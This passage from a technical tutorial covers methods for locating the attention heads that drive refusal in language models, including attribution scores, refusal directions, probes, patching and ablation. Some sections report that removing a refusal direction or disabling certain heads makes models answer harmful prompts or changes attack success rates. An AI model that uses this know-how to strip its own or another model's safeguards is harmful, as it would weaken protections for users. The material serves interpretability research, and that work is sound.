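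This is partly because the unembedding is a poor guide to what early and middle layers write. Oskin compared what mid-network components wrote with what later components read. The correlation was −0.02 when he interpreted the writing through the unembedding, and +0.28 when he described both sides in the reading layer's terms. A near-zero DLA for an early head may therefore mean only that the unembedding is the wrong way to interpret its output.

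### Credit for output that a later head erases

The derivation assumes that everything a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end, but a later component can read a vector from the stream and write its negative. Suppose a fourth head in the example wrote −0.9 times head A's output. It would score −2.25, leaving only 0.25 of A's contribution, but A would still rank first with a score of 2.5.

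Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer. They tracked how much of a head's output $b$ remained in a later residual stream $a$ with the projection ratio

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it remains. For head 2 in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the first two layers and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer were writing against it, and together they removed about 91% of its output. When the researchers stopped the six heads from reading the first head's output, the ratio stayed at 0.91. This shows that the six heads were responding to the output and did not just happen to write in the opposite direction.

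The erasure shows up in the attribution scores. Across 30 samples of training text, the direct contributions of the early head and its erasers had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasers removed 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

The researchers then built four prompts on which the early head had a high but misleading score. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". DLA showed the early head favouring "bottom" over "top". When the researchers replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated passages, its score hardly changed. If the score had depended on the cupboard sentence, the head should have lost it, as four other high-scoring heads did in the same test. The early head wrote much the same vector whatever its input, and that vector happened to point towards "bottom".

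Janiak and colleagues examined one head in one small model, so how common the problem is in larger models is unknown. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, because a constant vector would help some answers and hurt others, and its scores would tend to cancel. This works less well for refusal, because harmful prompts share one set of refusal tokens and one set of compliance tokens. A head that always writes the same vector would get the same score on every prompt, and averaging would make it look reliable. Subtracting the head's score on harmless prompts would reveal this, as would their other test, which replaces the head's input with unrelated text and recomputes its DLA.

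### The argument for preferring it to patching

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that DLA is the better choice for some questions, even though these failures suggest intervening on every head instead, for example by activation patching. They gave models several worked examples of an unknown arithmetic operator, one of them wrong, and looked for heads that resolve the conflict badly. Patching an early head that registers the wrong example would remove the conflict and improve the answer, so the head would look like part of the resolving mechanism when it had only supplied the evidence. DLA measures what each head contributes directly, given the evidence it actually receives.

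Similarly, when a researcher replaces the activation of a harm-detecting head with its activation from a harmless prompt, the model stops refusing, so the head appears on the map alongside the heads that write the refusal. A researcher who wants to find only the heads that write the refusal has a reason to use direct logit attribution (DLA).

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that attribution does not guarantee causal influence, so they tested the heads they had chosen by disabling them. They had chosen the heads whose support for the correct operator over the wrong one fell most when the wrong example appeared. Disabling five, eight or ten of these heads improved accuracy in all four models, by 0.9% to 10.3% relative to the unmodified model. Disabling random heads reduced accuracy every time. In four of the twelve settings, the improvement was smaller than its reported margin of error, but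 the result was still well above that for random heads.

This is good evidence that the list contains heads that matter, but weaker evidence for choosing DLA over patching, because the researchers argue for that choice on principle and do not compare the two methods' lists. Their other group of heads, chosen without DLA by attention and sensitivity to the wrong example, did about as well, with improvements of up to 11.1%. Disabling a head also removes its indirect effects, so the test cannot show that the direct contribution was what mattered.

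A head's direct contribution also doesn't show where a change began. When Jiao and colleagues disabled the early group of heads, the wrong example reduced the late heads' support for the correct operator by less. Some of what DLA measured in the late heads therefore came from earlier heads. As the reply says, DLA isolates the last step to the output, but it cannot show whether the head at that step determined the result or relayed one computed elsewhere.

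### Scoring contributions by source position

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its DLA can be split further. With the attention weights $A_{ij}$, value vectors $v_j$ and output matrix $W_O$ of the head, the contribution from source position $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{A_{ij}\,(d \cdot W_O v_j)}{\rho},$$

and adding up $c_j$ over all positions gives the head's DLA. Suppose that, of head A's output (3, 1, 0), the part (2, 0, 0) comes from the harmful word and (1, 1, 0) from the chat template. The contributions are 2.0 and 0.5.

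Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use this split to find heads that retrieve information from a long text. Their method, LOCOS, takes a text in which one short passage, the needle, holds the answer. It scores each head by its contribution to the answer token from the needle, minus its contribution from an equal length of other text:

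$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \; - \; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j,$$

where $n$ is the length of the needle and $N$ that of the whole text. Here $\phi_j$ is like $c_j$, but with the answer token's unembedding row in place of $d$ and, in the formula as published, without the normalisation. A head that promotes the answer equally from everywhere scores zero.

The split shows how much a head contributes to the answer, which attention weights alone do not. In one of the paper's illustrations, a head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing to the answer, "Yuki", while another puts 8% there and contributes 1.3. To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues disabled the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their query vectors, which determine where they attend, with averages. A standard score for text overlap between the model's answers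 and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to 0. Disabling the top 50 heads from the best existing attention-based method lowered it to 0.292.

The test may be circular, since removing heads chosen for raising the answer's logit will lower that logit. To check this, Gema and colleagues also disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit mainly from text outside the needle. Retrieval hardly suffered, which is evidence against circularity. The evidence is weaker than it might seem, because a head can also get a negative score by using text in the needle to lower the answer's logit, and removing such a head should not hurt retrieval anyway.

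LOCOS still counts only direct contributions, and in several models its top heads cluster in late layers. Causal patching also favoured late layers in the two models where the researchers tried it, so the clustering is probably not just a bias of the score. But the two methods mostly picked different heads, and their top tens shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the LOCOS heads as important collectively, without assuming that each one matters by itself.

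The same split can guide an intervention. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which a user's instruction contradicts the system prompt, in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. For each head, they compared how much the two instructions contributed to the first token of the reply, again ignoring normalisation. Where the user's instruction contributed more, they strengthened the head's value vectors for the system prompt and weakened those for the user's text. On one set of conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 83.5% of the time, up from 6.8%. They edited many heads at once, so the result supports the approach but doesn't confirm any single head's score.

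For refusal, scoring by source position could separate heads that draw on the harmful word from heads that draw on the template, such as those that attend to an empty reasoning section. By the later layers, however, earlier heads have moved information between positions, so the vector at the last template token may already hold the model's classification of the whole request. A large contribution from that token would show where the head read the information, but not which words in the prompt it came from.

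## Ranking heads by contrast between two prompt sets

A high direct logit attribution shows that a head pushes towards refusal on harmful prompts, but the head may push just as hard when someone asks for a dinner recipe. To find heads whose contribution depends on the prompt, a researcher scores each head on both prompt sets and subtracts one average from the other. If $T$ is the set of prompts that trigger refusal, $U$ is the other set, and $s(h,x)$ is the score of head $h$ on prompt $x$, the contrastive score is

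$$\Delta(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} s(h,x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} s(h,x).$$

The score $s$ can be the head's contribution to the refusal logit difference or the projection of the head's output onto a refusal direction. Some researchers instead measure how cleanly the head's output separates the two prompt sets, regardless of the size of the difference. These three scores can rank the same heads differently.

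### How the ranking reverses

In the three-head example, the refusal-minus-compliance vector $d$ was (2, −1, 0) and the scale $\rho$ was 2. Suppose the scale is also 2 on harmless prompts, where the components write these vectors:

| Component | Vector on harmless prompts | DLA, harmful | DLA, harmless | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2.8, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Head B | (0, 0.5, 5) | 2.0 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
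| Head C | (−2, 0, 1) | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Embedding and MLPs | (−2.8, 0.5, −4) | 0.5 | −3.05 | 3.55 |
| Final residual stream | (−2, 2, 2) | 3.0 | −3.0 | 6.0 |

In the same model, head A ranks first by DLA on harmful prompts, and head B ranks first by contrast. DLA finds heads that push towards refusal, while contrast finds heads whose push depends on the prompt. Head A adds more than two logits whatever the user asks, so its contrast score is almost zero.

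The rankings measure different things. Removing A's contribution would lower the logit difference on harmful prompts from 3.0 to 0.5, while removing B's would lower it only to 1.0, so refusal depends more on A. But of the 6.0 logits that separate the two sets, B supplies 2.25 and A only 0.2, so A explains almost nothing about why the model refuses one request and answers another. Siu and colleagues found this pattern in whole layers. MLPs generally wrote towards refusal on both sets, while several attention layers did so only on harmful prompts.

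The contrast also predicts the direct effect of swapping a head's vector. If a researcher replaced B's vector on harmful prompts with its average on harmless prompts, while keeping the scale and every other component fixed, the logit difference would fall by exactly 2.25.

A change in scale alone can create a contrast. If the embedding and MLPs had written (0, −1, −4) on harmless prompts too, the scale on those prompts would have been 1.28 instead of 2. Head C would then score −3.13 on harmless prompts and have a contrast of +1.13, even though it wrote the same vector every time. Researchers should compare the two sets' average scales and, if they differ, recompute the contrast with one shared scale.

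Weng and colleagues use a version of this score for whole attention and MLP layers. They apply the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream just before and just after each module, and record how much the refusal measure rises. The changes add up to the total, even though the measure is not linear, because the stream after one module is the stream before the next. The method is harder to apply to individual heads because heads in the same layer write to the stream at the same time, so they have no "before" and "after" unless the researcher imposes an order.

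### Deriving a refusal direction

The second version of the score replaces the vector $d$, which depends on a list of words, with a direction found in the model's activations. The usual method is difference in means, an existing technique that Arditi and colleagues applied to refusal. The researcher runs both prompt sets through the model, averages the residual stream $x^{(\ell)}$ at one layer $\ell$ and one token position, and subtracts:

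$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{p \in T} x^{(\ell)}(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{p \in U} x^{(\ell)}(p).$$

In the example, the averages after the last layer are (2, −2, 2) and (−2, 2, 2), so the refusal direction there is their difference, (4, −4, 0). The third coordinate is 0 because it is 2 in both averages. The direction also includes any other difference between the prompt sets, such as length.

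Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate. To choose among them, researchers test what happens when they remove a candidate from the stream. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length 1, removal replaces $x$ with

$$x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r,$$

which leaves nothing along $\hat r$ and changes nothing at right angles to it. Siu and colleagues fixed the position at the last token of the chat template, tried every layer, and kept the one where removal made the model answer the most harmful prompts. This gave layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B, 14 in Phi-4-Mini, 17 in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 19 in Qwen3-4B.

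*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead computes a direction for every layer and defines $T$ as the prompts the model refused, whether or not they were harmful. It takes activations at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B, which in Llama's standard template is the marker that closes the user's turn. A map based on a Llama direction therefore describes what heads write several tokens before the reply begins.

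Researchers should test a direction before using it to score heads. In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, Leung (2026) repeated Arditi and colleagues' experiment on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the direction lowered refusal on held-out harmful prompts, while removing a random direction did not. This control is useful because removing any direction might damage the model enough to disrupt refusal. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless prompts more often.

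Passing this test doesn't make the direction unique. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, because it is too vague, or because the model lacks an ability. The directions were geometrically distinct, though those for safety and content policy resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Yet steering the model with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal.

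Two directions can control behaviour equally well and still rank the heads differently. Suppose two studies use the unit directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in a two-dimensional stream. A head that writes (1, 0) scores 1.0 on the first direction and 0.6 on the second. A head that writes (0.5, 0.9) scores 0.5 on the first and 1.02 on the second. The two studies would rank different heads first, and a steering experiment might not show which direction to prefer. A researcher can check for this by ranking the heads with directions from several prompt sources and seeing which heads stay near the top.

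### Projecting heads onto the direction

To score a head, Siu and colleagues' formula takes the difference between its average outputs on the two sets, $\bar o_h^{\,T} - \bar o_h^{\,U}$, and measures how much of the refusal direction that difference supplies:

$$\alpha(h) = \frac{(\bar o_h^{\,T} - \bar o_h^{\,U}) \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

They apply it to whole attention and MLP layers, but it works the same way for heads. In the example, A supplies 0.025 of the direction, B 0.44, and C nothing. The embedding and MLPs supply the remaining 0.54.

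These shares must add up to 1 because the residual stream at a given layer is the sum of everything written before it, so the direction is the sum of the components' differences. A script can check this by adding the shares of the embedding, every earlier head and every earlier MLP, plus any biases. The total will usually differ from 1 if the script reads the direction at one token position and the head outputs at another. This check would quickly show whether the two positions that Siu and colleagues describe are a mistake in the text or a real mismatch in the code.

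Some studies instead report cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the lengths of both vectors. It can show whether an activation points the same way as the refusal direction, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses it this way for whole prompts. It is a poor measure of a head's contribution because it ignores the length of the vector the head writes. A head that writes a vector of length 0.01 exactly along the direction gets the maximum score of 1.

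### Measuring separation instead of size

The third version measures how reliably a head distinguishes the two sets. The simplest form is the standardised difference, which divides the contrast by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's scores within each set:

$$\frac{\Delta(h)}{\sigma(h)}.$$

Suppose A's contribution varies by 0.05 within each set, while B's varies by 0.9. Their standardised differences are 0.2/0.05 = 4 and 2.25/0.9 = 2.5. A ranks first again because the change in its contribution between harmful and harmless prompts, though small, is very consistent.

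A probe measures separation using the head's whole output vector, so it can detect information that doesn't lie along $d$ or $r$. Weng and colleagues trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the output of each attention or MLP layer. They reported the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe. Like the standardised difference, AUC doesn't depend on scale, so dividing all of a head's scores by a thousand wouldn't change it.

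This is why heads with almost no variation can be misleading. An early head might attend almost entirely to the chat template, which is identical in every prompt. Its output would then be nearly constant, varying only through the little attention that reaches the user's text. If that variation follows prompt length and the harmful prompts are longer, the standardised difference could be very large even though the head contributes nothing that matters. A head with no variation at all, like C, has a standardised difference of 0/0, which a script may report as an error or silently turn into a rank.

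The problem is easy to see on a plot of raw contrast against standardised difference, where these heads have high standardised values but raw values close to zero. One remedy is to drop every head whose raw contrast is below a minimum, such as 0.05 logits. Another is to add a small constant to $\sigma$ before dividing. The researcher should then vary the minimum or the constant, because there is little reason to list a head whose rank depends heavily on that choice.

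Probes can also separate prompts by memorising them. Each head in Llama-3.1-8B writes vectors in a 128-dimensional space, where a linear probe can separate up to 129 points under any labelling, provided the points are affinely independent. With 50 prompts in each set, perfect accuracy on the training prompts would therefore not be evidence that the head distinguishes the two sets. Researchers should report accuracy on new prompts, both for the probe and for one trained on shuffled labels, which should score near chance.

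### Heads that detect harm without driving refusal

A head can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly and have no effect on whether the model refuses. Weng and colleagues show why by comparing 18 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as chat assistants, with their post-trained versions. Probes could already detect harmfulness from the base models' attention layers, and post-training did not systematically improve the probes' accuracy. Yet the MLPs' combined push towards refusal on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, increased in all 18 pairs, so the models had the information before they learned to act on it in this way.

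A high probe score can also come from a head that only repeats what earlier components wrote. Weng and colleagues tested for this in whole layers by training one probe on the residual stream just before a module's output is added and another just after. If the second probe is no more accurate, the output added no new way of separating the prompts, even if it is informative by itself. Often, harmfulness was readable from an MLP output, but adding that output to the stream improved accuracy little or not at all.

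A head that detects harm but doesn't write refusal should have a high probe score and a small contrast in the refusal logit difference. Its probe score should also stay high on harmful prompts that the model answers. These signs are not enough to dismiss the head, because it may still cause refusal through later components.

Only an intervention can show whether attention outputs that carry a harm signal also affect refusals. Weng and colleagues took attention outputs from a harmful prompt, at layers selected for their harm signal, and inserted them into the run on the matching harmless prompt. With reasoning switched off, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 14 to 58 out of 100 in Gemma4-12B but stayed at 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. Selecting layers by harm signal therefore found outputs that changed refusals in only one of the two models.

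### Finding the direction and scoring heads on the same prompts

Projection scores are biased upwards when the same prompts define the direction and supply the head scores. Even if a head's output varies randomly and is unrelated to harm, its average will differ slightly between the two sets by chance. That difference becomes part of $r$, so the script measures how well the head's difference lines up with a direction that already contains it.

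The size of the bias follows from the formula. If the head's output has total variance $V$ (the sum of the variances of its coordinates), each set has $N$ independent prompts, and the head varies independently of the other components, its expected share is about

$$\frac{2V}{N\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

If $V$ is a tenth of $\lVert r \rVert^2$, this comes to 0.4% with 50 prompts per set and 0.08% with 256. If 1,024 heads together supplied the whole direction, their average share would be 0.1%, so with 50 prompts per set, a head that does nothing relevant could rank well above average.

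Siu and colleagues computed both the direction and the components' shares from the same training prompts. The bias from this reuse was probably small, because they had 256 harmful prompts and at most 39 components to score. Applying the same procedure to individual heads with fewer prompts would be much riskier.

Finding the direction and scoring the heads on the same prompts biases the scores. To remove this bias, a researcher can find the direction on half the prompts, score the heads on the other half, then swap the halves and average each head's two scores. Heads that ranked high by chance will drop in the ranking. Both prompts in a matched pair must go in the same half, or the halves will not be independent.

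Splitting the prompts doesn't help if both halves share a confound such as prompt length. Testing on prompts from another source is more informative. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* trained a refusal probe on refusals from AdvBench and ordinary answers from UltraChat. The probe was over 95% accurate on further prompts from the same sources, but this could not rule out that it had learned the style of AdvBench, so the researchers also tested it on JailbreakBench. Even a good result on a second benchmark of harmful requests does not separate harm from refusal, because the refused examples were all harmful requests and the answered ones came from ordinary conversations.

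### Signed and absolute rankings

The refusal probe from *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* also shows why the sign matters. The probe has weights $W$ and a constant $b$, and the researchers fed it the output $o_h$ of one head at a time to get the score

$$s(h) = W \cdot o_h + b.$$

They did this at the refusal cliff, the sudden drop at the end of the reasoning, and called the heads with strongly negative contributions "refusal suppression heads". Disabling a small number of them brought the attack success rate below 10% in poorly aligned models. A ranking by absolute value would mix these heads with the ones that promote refusal, so disabling the top-ranked heads could weaken refusal, strengthen it, or leave it unchanged if the effects cancelled.

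The constant $b$ is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect a signed ranking. But a head that writes nothing scores $b$ instead of zero, so researchers should subtract $b$ before labeling heads positive or negative or ranking them by absolute value.

A contrastive score is also ambiguous because its sign shows how a head's contribution changes between prompt sets, not whether the head promotes or opposes refusal. A head that contributes −0.5 on harmful prompts and −2.0 on harmless ones has a contrast of +1.5, yet it opposes refusal on both. Disabling it could make the model refuse more, while replacing its output on harmful prompts with its harmless average could make the model refuse less. A map should therefore give each head's average on both sets as well as the difference. Plotting the two averages against each other separates heads like A, which strongly promote refusal on both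 sets, from heads like B. It also shows heads like C, which a contrastive ranking misses because they oppose refusal equally on both sets.

### Heads after the chosen layer

A direction taken from the middle of the network can only contain what components have written by that point. Siu and colleagues found their direction for Gemma-2-2B at the input of layer 13, so their analysis covers only the embedding and layers 0 to 12, half of the model's 26 layers. A head in layer 20 therefore has no score, which is different from a score of zero. The omission could matter a great deal, because in the post-trained models that Weng and colleagues studied, the last quarter of the network typically supplied more than 60% of the positive MLP contribution to refusal on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones.

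Projecting a late head's output onto a middle-layer direction may give a meaningless score, because later layers may represent refusal along a different vector. Computing $r^{(\ell)}$ at every layer and comparing neighbouring directions by cosine similarity would show how quickly the direction changes. If the cosine between layer 13 and the last layer is near 1, one direction may serve for both. If it is low, the researcher needs a later direction for the later heads, or can score them by their contrast in the refusal logit difference, which works for heads at every layer.

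The sudden cutoff also affects comparisons between maps. A researcher who picks layer 14 instead of 13 adds a whole layer of heads to the ranking, and those heads may enter near the top. Before concluding that two maps disagree, it helps to re-rank only the heads that both could have scored.

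## Testing the ranking by intervening on heads

Researchers calculate direct logit attribution and contrastive scores from activations recorded in ordinary runs, so neither shows whether the model depends on a head. To test this, they change the head's output during a run and measure how the logits respond. Unlike direct logit attribution, this measurement includes the head's effects through later heads and MLPs.

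### Activation patching in both directions

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the standard test with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and record the logits.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one. All later layers then compute from the altered residual stream.

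If $L$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the head's effect is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{Colosseum}}}{L_{\text{Eiffel}} - L_{\text{Colosseum}}}.$$

If $L$ is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and −2 in the patched run, the effect is 0.25. Patching in this direction tests sufficiency, or how far the head's output can move the answer when everything else comes from the Colosseum prompt. To test necessity, the researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt, replaces the head's output with its output on the Colosseum prompt, and measures how far $L$ falls.

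The two tests can produce opposite results. Let $x$ and $y$ represent two heads, each variable equal to 1 when its head carries its Eiffel Tower output and 0 when it carries its Colosseum output.

| How later layers use the heads | Effect of removing $x$ (necessity) | Effect of inserting $x$ (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| They need both: $M = xy$ | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough: $M = x + y - xy$ | 0 | 1 |

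Testing in only one direction would miss both heads in one of these cases. For a refusal map, the two prompts are a matched pair of harmful and harmless requests. The refusal logit difference at the first token measures both effects, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

How the researcher alters the prompt also affects which heads stand out. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda either replaced the repeated name with the other name in the sentence or added random noise to its embedding. They patched each head on 500 prompts and counted it as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured output by probability, the name swap detected three of four S-inhibition heads, one of three name movers, and neither of the two heads that identify a repeated name. Noise detected two S-inhibition heads, no name movers, and one of the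 repeated-name heads. All the detected heads belong to the published circuit.

Noise also gave head 0.10 a negative effect, although this head helps on normal prompts by attending from the second mention of the name to the first. Under noise, that attention largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that ordinary text does not produce, so they recommend swaps. They also prefer the logit difference to probability. If the right answer's probability is already near zero in the altered run, a head that works against that answer can hardly lower it, so its effect can go undetected.

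### What to put in the head's place

Researchers also test heads by ablation, which replaces a head's output in order to delete information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe three common replacements:

- zero ablation uses a vector of zeros;
- mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts;
- resampled ablation uses the head's output on another prompt, which makes it a form of activation patching.

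Setting a head's output to zero is arbitrary, because the output may never be close to zero and later layers may depend on its constant part. Mean and resampled ablation keep the part of the output that is constant across the chosen prompts and remove only the part that varies.

The table shows how much this matters in the three-head example. It gives the average fall in the refusal logit difference on harmful prompts, counting only direct effects and holding the scale fixed.

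| Head | Zeros | Average over harmless prompts | Average over both sets | Average over harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 0 |
| C | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros column matches direct logit attribution and the harmless column matches the contrastive score, so the two columns put different heads first. Replacing a head's output with its average over the harmful prompts makes every head look unimportant, because each head still contributes about as much towards refusal as it usually does.

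Mean and resampled ablation can also disagree. For example, if a head writes 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and an MLP then squares its input, resampling leaves the MLP's output at 1. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with 0, a value the head never writes, and this changes the MLP's output to 0.

Even the name of a method can mislead. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" for making a head attend equally to the current and all earlier positions. The head still writes an average of value vectors from the current prompt, so its output varies with the text, whereas ordinary mean ablation makes it write the same vector each time. Researchers also need to report which token positions they alter. Zeroing a head at every position removes what it wrote at a harmful word earlier in the prompt, but zeroing it only at the last token leaves that earlier output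 in place.

The same choices arise when a researcher tests the whole selected circuit by ablating everything outside it. On the indirect-object task, researchers usually measure faithfulness as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that survives. Wang and colleagues got 87% by this measure. Miller and colleagues found that such scores are very sensitive to small changes in method, and that no two of seven earlier circuit studies had made the same combination of choices. For example, if a researcher restores the circuit's activations in a run on the altered prompt, the restored information also reaches components outside the circuit, because they read the same residual stream. Ablating every edge outside the circuit in a run on the original prompt prevents this. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researcher's method, and that the choice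 of ablation determines which task the circuit has to perform.

### Attribution patching and where it fails

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each head, so testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 passes per prompt in each direction. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all heads from two forward passes and one backward pass.

Let $a$ be a head's output in the run to be altered and $a + \delta$ its output in the other run. Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of that output, with the rest of the input fixed. A Taylor expansion gives

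$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $\nabla M$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only $\nabla M \cdot \delta$. The two forward passes supply $\delta$ for every head, and the backward pass supplies every gradient.

The estimate is exact if $M$ changes linearly between the two outputs, but the softmax that sets a later head's attention is nonlinear. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two positions, with weight $1/(1+e^{-z})$ on the first, and patching an earlier head lowers $z$ from 4 to −4. The weight falls from 0.98 to 0.02, a drop of 0.96. The slope at $z = 4$ is only about 0.018, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.14.

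Including the second-order term gives a much better prediction of 0.69. But if $z$ fell to −12, the true drop would be 0.98, while the first-order prediction would be 0.28 and the second-order prediction 2.46. The second-order prediction would then be about twice as far off as the first-order one, so adding the second-order term can make the estimate worse when the patch is large.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports both outcomes in real models. The error came mainly from the layers after the patched component, as in this example, rather than from curvature at the component itself. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the paper's correction reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18% to 12% of the range of true effects. In Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the patch into five smaller steps and correcting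 each one reduced the error to 18%.

The researchers also use the size of the correction, relative to the first-order estimate, as a warning sign:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}.$$

In Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score is better for choosing which heads to patch directly than for rejecting estimates.

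Attribution patching fails completely when the gradient is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this happens with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unmodified model's output, because the divergence is at its minimum at the unmodified run. Zhou and colleagues scored refusal heads with a divergence of this kind. Speeding up their method with attribution patching from the unmodified run would give every head a score of zero.

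### How closely the estimates match direct patching

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 50 indirect-object prompts. Activation patching measured an effect of 0.765 for head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) and ranked it 7th. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's warning score was 1.32, far above the threshold.

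Even so, the two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads and 25 of their top 26. The missing head must be L4H11 both times, because activation patching placed it in these lists and attribution patching did not. Two methods can therefore overlap by 95% even when one makes a large error about an important head. The correction recovered all 20 heads, but the rank correlation over all 144 (Kendall's $\tau$) barely changed, from 0.568 to 0.567.

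In a much larger model, the two methods agreed far more on the top heads than on the full ranking. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, the two methods' effect sizes had a Pearson correlation of 0.983, but their rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. The top-20 sets overlapped by 95%, the top 50 by 90%, and the top 150 by 91%.

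These figures are compatible because a few heads with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation gives every head's rank equal weight. If 20 heads have effects between 0.05 and 1, and the other 5,100 lie within 0.001 of zero, estimation errors of 0.001 can thoroughly reorder the 5,100 without moving any of them into the top 20. The low Spearman correlation probably reflects this reordering, so it is weak evidence about the heads a researcher would select. A map should not include exact ranks for heads whose effects are smaller than the estimation error.

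However, the rankings can disagree about the top heads. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, Zhang and Wang found an overlap of 70% for the top 5 heads and 49% for the top 20. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the top-5 overlap was 46%. These figures seem to be averages over single-prompt rankings, because two lists of five can only overlap by a multiple of 20%. Averaging the scores over prompts before ranking would probably improve agreement, but a researcher should still check a sample of heads on each new task.

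Agreement between attribution patching and activation patching also depends on the model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched the attention outputs of whole layers in two robot-control models. The Pearson correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. When Wulff and Cangelosi reversed directions such as "left" in the instruction, attribution patching predicted effects near zero or slightly positive in several π0.5 layers where activation patching measured strongly negative ones.

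In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with the true effects for edges in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found an $R^2$ of 0.27. The estimates were typically about twice the true effects. People often distrust attribution patching because of this result, but it applies to individual edges in one small model, so it doesn't contradict the much closer agreement for heads in Llama-3.1-70B. Despite the poor estimates of size, ranking edges by attribution patching recovered circuits previously mapped by hand better overall than the slower competing method.

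### Self-repair hides important heads

Testing one head at a time can fail even when the measurement is exact, because the rest of the model responds to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer can cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would be an obvious cause of such backups. The paper also found that late MLP layers push down the most likely next token. If a head that promotes this token is missing, these MLPs presumably push the token down less, which would partly make up for the loss.

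Some of the repair involves no backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and the MLP run in parallel. Only the final normalisation comes after that head, yet some self-repair still occurred when the head was removed. Removing a head can shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up what remains. In the three-head example, removing head B lowers the scale from 2 to 1.83, so the logit difference falls by 1.9 instead of 2.0. The study divides each head's self-repair into parts due to normalisation, MLPs and other heads, but the effect was so noisy that a single number could hardly summarise it.

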